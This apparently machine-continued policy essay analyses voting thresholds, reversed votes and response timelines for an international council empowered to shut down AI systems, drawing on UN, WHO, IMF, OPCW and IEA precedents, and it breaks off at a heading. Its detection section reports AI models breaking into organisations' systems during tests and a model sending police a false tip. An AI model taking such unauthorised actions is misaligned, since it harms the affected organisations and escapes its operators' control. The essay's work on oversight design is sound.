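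Some governments may choose not to vote, to avoid offending an ally. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) shows that when voting has a downside for the voter and people vote only if they expect to affect the outcome, the majority's preferred option can lose its advantage even in a very large electorate. A council of fifteen is too small for this finding to apply directly, but abstention is another reason to define "available" carefully.

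The jury theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether AI is causing the attacks, but there may not be one to whether to shut the model down, if the order would save patients in one country and endanger patients in another. A member can read the evidence correctly and still vote no for that reason, so the error rates do not describe this disagreement.

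### A majority in each of two groups

A double majority requires a majority in each of two groups of members. Suppose five of the fifteen members host most of the world's AI computing. An order then needs at least three votes from those five and six from the other ten, or nine in total.

| Rule | Passes in a real emergency | Passes in a false alarm | Real emergency, six always vote no | False alarm, six always vote yes |
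|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 0.996 | 0.050 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 10 of 15 | 0.939 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 3 of 5 and 6 of 10 | 0.911 | 0.008 | 0 to 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.38 |

With independent members, the double majority is slightly worse than ten out of fifteen on both errors, because a motion with many votes overall can still fail in the group of five. Its results against a bloc of six depend on how the bloc is split between the two groups. If all six are in the group of ten and vote yes in a false alarm, the order passes with probability 0.16, which is better than under the two-thirds rule. If two of the six are in the group of five, the probability is 0.38, which is worse. If the bloc always votes no, an order is impossible unless exactly two of its members are in the group of five.

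The better argument for a double majority is that an order works best when the states able to carry it out support it, which is also the argument for the MIRI agreement's two-power consensus. But three of the five computing states can block an order, and they may be the three that host the model.

A milder rule would require eight votes, including at least two from the five computing states. If members vote independently, it would pass a justified order with probability 0.990 and an unjustified one with probability 0.046. If a bloc of six outside the computing group voted yes in a false alarm, the order would pass with probability 0.47, compared with 0.80 under a plain majority. In the invented case, A, B and C could no longer block an order by themselves if the other two computing states supported it.

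## How existing international bodies vote in emergencies

Governments have written emergency voting rules into treaties since the 1940s, so drafters can compare the arithmetic of a supermajority vote with real procedures. Five international bodies have relevant rules: the UN Security Council, the World Health Organization (WHO), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the International Energy Agency (IEA). *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new AI bodies, leaves open whether such bodies should decide by consensus or simple majority. The treaties of the five existing bodies prescribe neither for their main emergency powers.

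Two of the five use a reversed vote, under which a measure takes effect unless a set majority votes to stop it. Members who don't vote therefore make it easier to act, whereas in an ordinary vote they usually make it harder.

| Body | Who decides | Threshold | Deadline | What is ordered | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 15 states | 9 votes and no veto | None | Sanctions or force, binding on all UN members | Embargo on Iraq in four days (1990); blocked over Ukraine (2022) |
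| UN General Assembly, emergency session | All UN members | Two-thirds of votes cast | Can meet within 24 hours | Recommendations only | 141–5 on Ukraine (2022) |
| WHO | Director-General, after expert advice | No vote needed | 48 hours to seek agreement with the affected state | Non-binding recommendations | COVID-19 (2020), mpox (2022) |
| IMF | Executive Board | 85% of voting power | None | Suspension of certain IMF rules for up to a year | No known use |
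| OPCW | Executive Council of 41 states | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it | 12 hours | Inspection of a suspected site | No known use |
| IEA, oil sharing | Secretariat, unless the Governing Board stops it | Goes ahead unless a special majority votes to stop it | 8 days to confirm, 15 more to carry out | Cuts in oil use and sharing of supplies | No known use |
| IEA, stock release | Governing Board | Agreement of all members, in practice | None | Sale of oil from national reserves | Six times, most recently in March 2026 |

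### Nine votes and no veto

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, the Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes for any decision that is not procedural. Each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. Once the council has found a threat to peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force, and every UN member has to comply.

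The council can act quickly when the permanent members agree. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the council condemned the invasion the same day by 14 votes to none, with Yemen not taking part. Four days later it imposed a trade embargo by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining.

In February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, eleven of the UN Security Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw. China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The resolution would have passed under a two-thirds rule with no veto.

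The other members then used a procedure that the General Assembly created in 1950 for this situation. Nine members of the council, or a majority of all UN members, can call the Assembly into an emergency special session within 24 hours. The council's vote to call a session is procedural, so permanent members cannot veto it. On 27 February the same eleven members voted for a session, and on 2 March the Assembly demanded Russia's withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. But the Assembly can only recommend, and Russia did not withdraw.

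The earlier calculations assumed that each voter would vote yes in a real emergency with probability 0.8. Under that assumption, a nine-vote rule with no veto would pass 98% of justified orders. The share would fall to 33% if every unconvinced permanent member used its veto, or to about 59% if half of those members abstained instead.

The Charter's rule against judging one's own case is too narrow to prevent this. A party to a dispute must abstain from decisions about settling it peacefully, but a permanent member can still veto sanctions against itself. An AI treaty that copied this wording would let country A in the invented case vote against shutting down its own company's model. The treaty's abstention rule should therefore explicitly cover emergency orders.

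### One official decides

Under the WHO's International Health Regulations, one person, the Director-General, decides whether there is a "public health emergency of international concern". The Director-General first consults the state where the outbreak is happening and takes non-binding advice from a committee of outside experts. If the Director-General and that state cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General still takes the question to the committee and makes the final decision.

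The committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency only after the committee met again on 30 January and advised him to. Between the two meetings, confirmed cases worldwide rose from about 600 to nearly 8,000. Tedros could have acted on 23 January, but he deferred to the divided committee even though no voting rule required him to.

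WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency on 23 July 2022, two days after his expert committee had opposed doing so by nine to six. Any rule requiring a majority of the committee would have prevented the declaration. It is still hard to say whether the decision was right. The outbreak was serious but much smaller than COVID-19, with about 87,000 confirmed cases and 140 deaths by the time the emergency ended in May 2023, and nobody knows how much the declaration helped.

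Governments can tolerate this much discretion because the declaration requires very little of them. It allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which states are free to ignore. In January 2020 the WHO did not recommend travel restrictions, but many governments, including the United States, imposed them within days.

Amendments in force since 19 September 2025 add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It requires an emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

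- It has spread widely across several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is overwhelming health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid and coordinated international action.

The Director-General also decides whether this level applies, and the recommendations remain non-binding. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so they do not apply to it.

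Christoph's crisis levels would need definitions as specific as these. The MIRI agreement and the ISIA draft would let one official change binding limits alone for thirty days, which is considerably more power than governments have given the WHO's Director-General. In the invented case, a WHO-style official could reasonably warn every hospital and circulate the attackers' methods without a vote, but the WHO's record gives no support for letting the same official switch off the model.

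### Eighty-five percent of the votes

The IMF lends to countries in financial trouble, and its members' voting power depends mainly on the size of their economies. If an emergency or unforeseen circumstances threaten the fund's activities, Article XXVII of its founding treaty lets the Executive Board suspend certain rules, including some on the conditions for using the fund's money, on repayment and on charges. A suspension requires 85% of the total voting power and lasts at most a year. The Board of Governors, on which every member sits, can extend it by up to two more years, also with 85%. The Executive Board can end it at any time by a simple majority of the voting power.

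The International Monetary Fund can suspend certain rules in an emergency with 85% of the votes. The United States holds about 16.5%, so the other members cannot suspend them without it. On a fifteen-member AI council with equal votes, an 85% threshold would require thirteen votes. If members voted as assumed earlier, the council would approve only 40% of justified orders.

There is no public record of the IMF ever using this power. It responded to the COVID-19 pandemic without doing so. In April 2020, for example, the Executive Board doubled the amount a country could borrow in a year through the IMF's emergency lending programmes, a decision that did not require an 85% majority.

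A related decision from the pandemic, on whether the IMF should issue special drawing rights, did require 85%. Special drawing rights are a reserve asset that governments can exchange for dollars, euros and other currencies. Many governments wanted a large issue in spring 2020, but the US Treasury opposed it, arguing that most of the money would go to countries that did not need it. After a change of administration the United States supported the idea, and the governors approved an issue worth $650 billion in August 2021. American opposition was probably the main reason for the delay of more than a year.

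The IMF is a poor model for an AI council in one respect, because a very high voting threshold does much less harm at the IMF than it would at a council responding to a spreading attack. If the IMF's board fails to suspend a rule, the IMF continues to lend under its normal rules.

### Inspections that go ahead unless members stop them

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW administers, has the clearest reversed vote. Under Article IX, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote, within twelve hours of receiving the request, that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the state under suspicion may vote.

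Blocking an inspection takes three-quarters of the 41 members, or 31 votes, so the inspection normally goes ahead if eleven members don't vote against it, for whatever reason. An ally of the suspected state can't prevent an inspection by stalling. The suspected state can still take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, and it can cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

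The convention took effect in 1997, and there is no public record of any state requesting a challenge inspection, so the twelve-hour vote appears untested. Governments have had occasions to request one. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain accused Russia of having a secret chemical weapons programme but asked the OPCW only to test samples from Salisbury. A challenge inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the government that asked for it, and a request may reveal what its intelligence services know. The procedure might still deter cheating, though nobody can measure that.

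The closest real test of the vote proposed for AI is the ordinary two-thirds rule of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its full conference of member states first seeks consensus. If that fails, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours, after which the conference can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. In June 2018, a special session voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let the OPCW identify who had carried out chemical attacks. A body that prefers consensus can therefore outvote a major power.

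The two votes below show how much depends on what the two-thirds is a fraction of.

| Vote | Two-thirds of what | For | Against | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference, June 2018 | Votes cast | 82 | 24 | 71 | Passed |
| Executive Council, July 2020 | All 41 members | 29 | 3 | 28 | Passed |

The convention had 193 members in 2018, so the conference vote would have failed if it had required two-thirds of all members. The Executive Council's vote gave Syria 90 days to disclose its remaining chemical weapons, a deadline Syria missed. Only three states voted against the decision, but nine abstained, and it would have failed if two of its supporters had also abstained. The council voted more than three years after the attacks that led to the decision, largely because investigators had to establish who was responsible.

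Christoph's clause also leaves open how to count a member that attends but abstains. Counting abstentions as refusals lets hesitant governments block an order without voting against it. Excluding them would let a few states decide when most abstain, unless the treaty also sets a minimum number of yes votes.

### Oil sharing by reversed vote, oil releases by agreement

Oil-importing countries founded the IEA in 1974, after an oil crisis in which they had competed for scarce supplies. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (amended 2022), contains a more elaborate reversed vote. It works as follows:

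1. The secretariat, which is the agency's permanent staff, finds that the group's oil supplies have fallen by at least 7% of normal consumption, or can reasonably be expected to.
2. Within 48 hours, a committee of senior government officials meets to check the data.
3. Within a further 48 hours, the committee reports to the Governing Board, on which every member has a seat.
4. Within 48 hours of receiving the report, the board meets.
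5. The board then has 48 hours to stop the emergency measures, limit them or change the timetable. If it does nothing, members must carry them out within 15 days.

Each country then has to cut its oil consumption by 7%, or by 10% if the shortfall reaches 12%, and the members share the available oil by a formula. The original text, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1977), already included the wording of the reversed vote.

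The emergency measures of the International Energy Agency (IEA) are deliberately hard to stop. Each member has three general votes, plus more votes based on its oil consumption. Under the 2022 text, which covers 30 states, stopping the measures takes 60% of the combined votes and 68 of the 90 general votes, so at least 23 states must agree. Eight states can therefore keep the measures in force. The United States has 45 of the 190 combined votes, too few to stop the measures or keep them in force on its own. If the shortage affects only one country, 27 states must vote to stop the sharing, so that country needs only three allies to keep it going. The IEA now has 32 members, and the exact figures may have changed.

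Here, a reversed vote happens only if the secretariat starts the process. In case it hesitates, any member can ask it for a finding, and if it makes none within 72 hours, the question goes to the committee and then the board. But the board must then approve the measures by an ordinary majority, so the advantage of the reversed vote is lost.

The members have apparently never activated this system. The IEA's official history, written in the mid-1990s, records that individual countries had suffered shortfalls of 7% by then and that Sweden formally asked for action in 1979. In each case the members found another solution. The history describes the system as complex and likely to take some weeks to get fully running. During the 1980s, the IEA developed more flexible measures that the board could choose case by case, above all releasing oil from emergency stocks.

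Under its treaty, the International Energy Agency's (IEA) board must be unanimous to activate emergency measures that the treaty does not provide for. In practice, it seeks general agreement even when unanimity isn't required. As early as 1999, the Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA organization reflects autonomy, member consensus* reported that the board decided by consensus despite its elaborate voting rules. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions, all of them oil stock releases: one each in 1991, 2005 and 2011, two in 2022, and one in 2026.

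The sixth was by far the largest. A war in the Middle East began on 28 February 2026 and cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their previous level. The governments met on 10 March, and the IEA (2026) announced the next day that all 32 members had agreed to release 400 million barrels. That was more than double the 182.7 million barrels they released in 2022, according to Newsday (2026).

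Unanimity was therefore no obstacle to a quick decision, at least once the governments had met. It presumably helped that the United States, the largest member, wanted the release. In Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026), the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, describes the decision as agreement to a request from President Trump. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced that Japan would start releasing oil as early as 16 March without waiting for formal IEA approval, according to AOG Digital's *IEA Unleashes Record 400M Barrel Oil Stockpile Release Amid Iran War Disruptions*.

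Delivery took far longer than the decision. Each country released oil on a timetable suited to its circumstances, and the United States expected its 172 million barrels to take about 120 days. On 7 October the members agreed to speed up and to prioritize diesel, whose price had reached record highs in many markets (Abnett and Hansen, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*, 2026). A week later, members had released about 330 million barrels (Xinhua, *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*, 2026), and some had exceeded their pledges. In November the IEA expected some countries to release another 71 million barrels by the end of February 2027 (Lenta.ru, *Мировые запасы нефти решили откупорить*, 2026), almost a year after the vote.

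Governments have agreed on six releases but have never used the sharing system, which suggests that they avoid a drastic automatic measure when they can agree on a milder one. An AI treaty whose fast procedure covered only shutdowns might go unused for the same reason. The procedure should also cover demanding information and withdrawing suspicious customers' access.

### A reversed vote on an AI council

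The same assumed voters can illustrate a reversed vote on the fifteen-member council, if everyone who does not want to act votes to stop the order. The last two columns assume that a bloc of six members always votes together.

| Votes needed to stop an order | Goes ahead in a real emergency | Goes ahead in a false alarm | Real emergency, six always vote to stop it | False alarm, six never vote to stop it |
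|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.050 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 12 | above 0.9999 | 0.70 | 0.997 | 1 |

If every member votes, requiring eight votes to stop an order is the same as requiring eight to pass it, and requiring ten to stop it is the same as requiring only six to pass it. On this council, the three-quarters rule of the Chemical Weapons Convention would require twelve votes to stop an order, and 70% of false alarms would lead to one.

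If members judge independently, requiring ten votes to stop an order is worse than requiring a simple majority for most orders. When one alarm in ten is real, the ten-vote rule would be better only if a missed emergency were about 500 times as harmful as a false alarm. When half the alarms are real, a missed emergency would have to be about 55 times as harmful.

The reversed vote does much better against a bloc that shields a dangerous system. If six members are determined to prevent action, an order that takes ten votes to stop survives 91% of the time, compared with 44% under a simple majority. Absences also matter less, because if an attack cuts off five members, the other ten would all have to vote against the order to stop it.

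But the same rule lets a hostile bloc keep an order in force. If six states want to damage a competitor and refuse to vote to stop an order against it, the remaining nine cannot reach the ten votes needed to stop it. That risk is tolerable when the order demands logs or an inspection, but it would be reckless to accept it for a shutdown.

The reversed vote is therefore suited to gathering evidence. In the invented case, a finding by the scientific board could trigger a demand for the company's logs and inspections of the data centres in A, B and C, unless ten members objected within a few hours. The council would then have better information when it held an ordinary vote on a shutdown. The treaty could also copy the IEA's fallback and let any member bring the question to the council after a fixed time, so that the scientists could not block action by staying silent.

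Drafters could also use it to revoke the suspicious keys, but only for a short period. In the earlier example, missing a real emergency was 49 times as harmful as revoking the keys needlessly. That is just short of the 55 needed even if half of all alarms are real, so on these numbers an ordinary majority vote is slightly better unless members expect a bloc to shield the company.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

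IEA members have similar interests during an oil crisis. Most of them import oil, all suffer from high prices, and each contributes to a release of oil stocks roughly in proportion to its consumption. In the invented case, the countries under attack would benefit from a shutdown, while A would lose revenue from one of its most valuable companies. This looks more like the situation in the Security Council in 2022 than in the IEA in 2026, so I would not expect a unanimous decision within a day.

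Oil shortages are also easier to measure. The secretariat can compare supplies with the previous year's consumption, and every government understands a 7% fall in the same way. No comparable figure exists for AI incidents. If a reversed vote began with a disputed finding, the argument would move from the council to the scientists responsible for the finding, and governments would compete to appoint them.

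The greatest difference between these bodies and one for AI emergencies is that they deal mostly with states. The IMF suspends its own rules, and the WHO advises governments. The Security Council's embargo on Iraq was an order to states, which had to stop their own citizens and companies from trading with Iraq. The Council's later sanctions lists name particular people and companies, but national authorities still have to instruct the banks that freeze the money. AI companies operate the systems that an emergency order would need to stop, so an order to a company's home government would achieve nothing until that government had the legal power to pass it on.

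The IEA and the OPCW have partial answers to this. In many IEA countries, the law obliges oil companies to hold emergency stocks, which they can use in a crisis once the government authorises it. According to the IEA's update on the March decision (2026), members had committed about 412 million barrels by 15 March 2026, of which 117 million (28%) were company stocks of this kind. Governments could commit this oil within four days because the companies' duties were already in national law. The IEA's treaty also requires the secretariat to consult oil companies before it makes a finding, but gives them no vote. This is better than Christoph's proposal to seat company leaders on the council.

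The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires each member to apply its rules to private companies through national law, so inspectors can enter a privately owned chemical plant. An AI treaty would need every country that hosts large data centres to have the same kind of law, requiring developers and cloud providers to preserve their logs, admit inspectors and withdraw a model when their government relays a valid order. If countries A and B had passed such a law but C had not, copies of the model in C would keep running even after a vote of fifteen to none, until C's government found another legal basis to act.

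## Acting fast enough

Even with the right laws in every country, an order that comes a week late may be useless. The vote is only one of seven steps between the start of an incident and the moment a system stops:

1. **Detection:** somebody notices the harm and links it to an AI system.
2. **Report:** the developer tells its government.
3. **Notice:** the government tells the international body.
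4. **Convening:** the members meet while the scientists prepare their finding.
5. **Decision:** the members vote, or a few officials decide.
6. **Order:** the body instructs governments, which instruct companies.
7. **Execution:** companies revoke keys or stop machines, and somebody checks that they have.

The emergency deadlines in the Christoph plan cover only what the council does after it learns of a crisis. But in recent incidents, the longest delays came either before anyone could have called a meeting or after the decision.

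### Detection

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip had gone to spam, so no detective wasted time on it.

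If an international council had then spent 48 hours deciding what to do, that would have taken 2 of the 83 days, or about 2%. Most of the delay seems to have been in detection. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. That leaves at most 19 days between discovery and the call to the police.

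Serious incidents can go unnoticed as easily as a harmless tip. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests, and two of the three did not notice (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the intrusions to between April and July and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). It began that review only after OpenAI disclosed that two of its own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*).

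In the invented case, the hospitals notice the attack within minutes, but the intruders may have been inside the networks for weeks by then. An emergency vote cannot make up for that delay, though developers could shorten it by monitoring how customers use their models. Chinese guidelines from September 2025 recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

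### Reporting deadlines

Several laws and codes now tell AI developers how quickly to report an incident.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
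| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| California SB 53 | Other critical safety incident | 15 days |

The EU's code is voluntary, but developers of the most powerful models can use it to show they comply with binding duties in the EU AI Act. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Zhang and colleagues think this encourages companies to share information quickly, which seems right, since a company's lawyers will otherwise want to investigate first.

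All of these limits run from the moment the developer learns of the incident, so they don't speed up detection. If the false tip in Philadelphia had been serious enough to fall under a 24-hour rule, Anthropic could have reported it more than two months after it happened and still met the deadline. A treaty could partly correct this by requiring developers of powerful models to search their logs at set intervals, instead of waiting for bad news from a competitor.

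The time limits are also long for an attack that spreads in hours. The EU's two-day limit requires the disruption to be "irreversible". In the invented case, the company could dispute that it was and claim the five days allowed for a cybersecurity breach instead. California's 24-hour rule fits the case better, because patients are in danger.

These reports go to a domestic or EU authority, and no AI treaty obliges that authority to warn anyone else. Under the World Health Organization's rules, which provide a model for such warnings, a state has 48 hours to assess a report of a possible international health emergency and then 24 hours to notify the WHO. An AI treaty could avoid the second delay by having developers report to their government and the international body at the same time. Some governments would object that this lets a company disclose national vulnerabilities abroad, so the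 first notice might have to be limited to the AI model, the type of incident and the countries affected.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that, according to OpenAI, advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did. This recent threat to computers in many countries developed over a few days, though it was not a catastrophic AI incident.

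The public part of the PHP incident moved quickly. Attackers made their first known attempts on 17 October, and mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). A public warning went out on 20 October (eSecurity Planet, *PHP Warns of Two Critical Flaws as Emergency Patches Near*, 2026), and the next day security agencies told organisations to install the fixes or take their systems offline (Kelly, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, 2026). No international body had to vote, because the agencies gave advice and left each organisation to act on it.

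The earlier steps took far longer. Researchers had seen the bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because they thought nobody could exploit them. Earlier in 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to build working attacks and told the PHP Foundation, which began a response that lasted months (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*).

Patching was slow too. Operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). On 19 November, 29 days after the release, PHP was still repairing an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). A council that ordered an emergency patch would face the same delays wherever the software runs on other people's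 machines. Withdrawing a hosted model should be much quicker because one company controls it.

A council acting at that speed would also have had to rely on evidence that kept changing. On 23 October, the security research group Unit 42 connected an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the statement two days later. By the morning of 26 October, one laboratory's sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Yet the only confirmed successes were on decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy to attack, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*.

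A council that met on the 23rd might therefore have acted on a false report, and one that met on the 26th might have concluded that the danger was exaggerated. In December, the headline of Irei (2026), *PHP2Shell postmortem*, still left open whether the episode had been a "real emergency or mass hysteria". Emergency decisions will often rest on evidence this poor, which is a good reason to start with orders that are easy to reverse and to review them within days.

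### Acting first and reviewing later

Under the Christoph plan's two fast procedures, the full council has 48 hours to review an action approved by the chair and at least two deputies, and seven days to review a measure passed by the two-thirds vote.

The text doesn't explain whether an emergency action must go through both procedures or only one. If one is enough, the council can act even if the chair refuses. But Christoph writes that emergency actions "require" the officials' approval, so both may be required. The chair could then block an order that fourteen other members supported, which would restore the veto that the plan tries to remove.

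The most useful arrangement would have the officials act within about an hour and the council meet within 48 hours to vote on whether to continue. If two-thirds agree, the council would review the order again within seven days, by the ninth day at the latest. The chair's refusal should not stop the council from voting. Drafters would also need to set the majority for each review, which the plan does not specify.

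The number of deputies matters more than it seems. Suppose, as before, that each person votes yes with probability 0.8 in a real emergency and 0.3 in a false alarm. Also assume that the officials need one hour and the full council needs 24.

| Who must approve | Acts within an hour in a real emergency | Acts within an hour in a false alarm | Average time to a decision in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
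| Full council only | 0 | 0 | 24 hours |
| Chair and both of two deputies | 0.51 | 0.03 | 12 hours |
| Chair and any two of four deputies | 0.78 | 0.10 | 6 hours |

With four deputies instead of two, the officials would respond to far more real emergencies within the hour, and it would matter less if an attack cut one of them off. But they would also act on about four times as many false alarms.

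Whether that is acceptable depends on the order. In the earlier example, revoking the suspicious keys prevented 5 units of harm and caused 0.1. If one alarm in ten is real, letting the chair and two of four deputies revoke keys is worthwhile as long as waiting a day would forfeit more than about 2% of the benefit. For a shutdown that prevents 8 units of harm and causes 1, that threshold is at least 15%. It rises to 60% if hospitals depend on the model so heavily that the shutdown causes 4 units. These thresholds are somewhat too strict because they count the full harm of a wrongful order, which the council might cancel within two days. Even so, there is a strong case for letting three people revoke keys but only a weak one for letting them shut down a widely used model.

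A company may also contest the order. Christoph provides for an expedited hearing within 48 hours in disputes that involve immediate safety risks, and lets the council impose provisional measures in the meantime. An emergency clause should state that the order applies while the hearing is pending, because otherwise any company could delay compliance by two days by filing a complaint.

The MIRI agreement gives emergency powers to fewer people, but for longer. The head of its technical body can change the limits on training and research for thirty days if "inaction poses a security risk", and needs the council's approval only after that. This is fifteen times as long as Christoph's 48 hours, but the powers are narrower, and a needless pause in training does much less harm than a needless shutdown.

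It is unclear whether the United States or China could cancel such a change before the thirty days are up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, and its notes describe rapid decisions as subject to that veto. Under this reading, one government could undo an emergency limit on the day it took effect. The technical body can also pause a training run, with no time limit, until it considers the run safe. The ordinary dispute procedure gives a state five days to answer an inquiry, which is too slow for an attack in progress.

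Bayer's rapid-response body and scientific crisis board could both meet within hours, drawing on live information from national authorities, but the plan doesn't specify who on the rapid-response body could issue an order, or by what vote. The plan's main advantage is at the sixth step. Bayer would give states a veto over the organisation's basic standards but not over technical enforcement, so the organisation could presumably remove an API from its register without asking any government. This would eliminate most of that step, provided the companies and cloud providers had connected their systems to the register.

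### Preparing before the emergency

Much of the time between a decision and its execution is spent on questions that governments could settle years earlier. A treaty could include template orders with blanks for the system's name, the sites and the time. Each member would confirm in advance which ministry receives an order, which law lets it instruct a company, and who answers the company's phone at night.

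Governments could go further and agree that certain facts automatically trigger an order. For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges stop trading for fifteen minutes, without a vote, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7%. This happened four times in March 2020. The halt is brief, and nobody can dispute the number that triggers it. Christoph proposes something similar for the worst breaches of the organisation's rules, where "verified" violations lead to an immediate loss of access to compute. But verification could take weeks, so the loss of access could come long after the breach. For AI, an automatic order seems reasonable for preserving logs, since a false alarm would do almost no harm.

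Standing teams would shorten the fourth step. Christoph's technical response team is on duty around the clock, but its technicians can't vote. The UN Charter requires every member of the Security Council to have a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so that the council can meet at short notice. An AI council would need the same rule, and its delegates would need written authority to vote on the milder orders without waiting for instructions from home. Otherwise a delegate may abstain because it is the middle of the night at home and no senior official is awake. The delegates would also need a way to communicate if the attack took down ordinary networks.

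Rehearsals would show whether any of this works. Christoph suggests simulating scenarios, including cyberattacks, to test the resilience of the governance system. There seem to be no published results from an exercise in which several governments timed a vote on shutting down an AI system. The RAND exercise mentioned earlier simulated a committee from one country. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more experience with international exercises. In June 2025, more than 70 countries took part in its 36-hour exercise simulating an accident at a Romanian nuclear power station, but it tested warnings and advice, not binding orders.

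A useful AI exercise would record how long each of the seven steps takes. Some drills should come without warning, and some should turn out to be false alarms, because delegates will learn to vote yes if every drill ends in a shutdown. The company could revoke a set of test keys in several countries to time the last two steps without affecting customers.

### The invented case on the clock

The table below follows one order, to revoke every key behind the hostile traffic in A, B and C. In the vote-first design, the company and the governments use all the time that existing rules allow, and the full council must vote. In the act-first design, the company reports to its government and the council together, a duty team is ready, and the chair and two deputies decide. Each cell shows how many hours a step takes, with the running total in brackets. An asterisk marks an assumed time.

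| Step | Vote first | Act first |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: tracing the traffic to the model | 6* (6) | 6* (6) |
| Report to A's government | 48, the EU code's limit (54) | 1* (7) |
| Notice to the council | 24, borrowed from the WHO (78) | 0* (7) |
| Convening and scientific finding | 24, as for a UN emergency session (102) | 2* (9) |
| Decision | 6* (108) | 1* (10) |
| Order | 6* (114) | 1* (11) |
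| Execution | 4* (118) | 2* (13) |

The attackers lose their access after nearly five days (118 hours) in the first design and after 13 hours in the second. Faster reporting and notice save 71 of the 105 hours, the duty team and the three officials save 27, and prepared orders save 7. If the company persuaded regulators that the disruption was reversible and took five days to report, the attackers would keep their access for 190 hours in the first design.

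This comparison overstates the delay under the vote-first design, because it assumes that countries that know their hospitals are offline would wait two days for a foreign company to file a report. If one of them alerts the council an hour after investigators trace the traffic, the vote-first total falls to 47 hours, including 30 for convening and voting. The council's own procedure is therefore the slowest part of the response to a visible attack like this one, and letting a few officials act first saves a good deal of time. For a quiet incident, such as stolen weights or an unnoticed intrusion, most of the delay is in detection and reporting. A treaty should let any member's report start the emergency procedure, so that the response doesn't depend on the company or its home government.

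In the act-first design, the full council would have to meet by hour 58, when it would have about two days of evidence on what happened after the company revoked the keys. If hostile traffic was still coming from the company's servers through new accounts, members would have a much stronger reason to vote for a shutdown. If it was coming only from machines the company doesn't run, shutting down the hosted model would cut off the hospitals that use it and leave the attackers online.

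## Limits that keep emergency power legitimate

In the act-first design, three officials cut off some of a company's customers within half a day, before most governments have a say. Some of those customers may be innocent. An emergency clause needs limits that give people who dislike an order a good reason to accept it.

### Three reasons to accept an order

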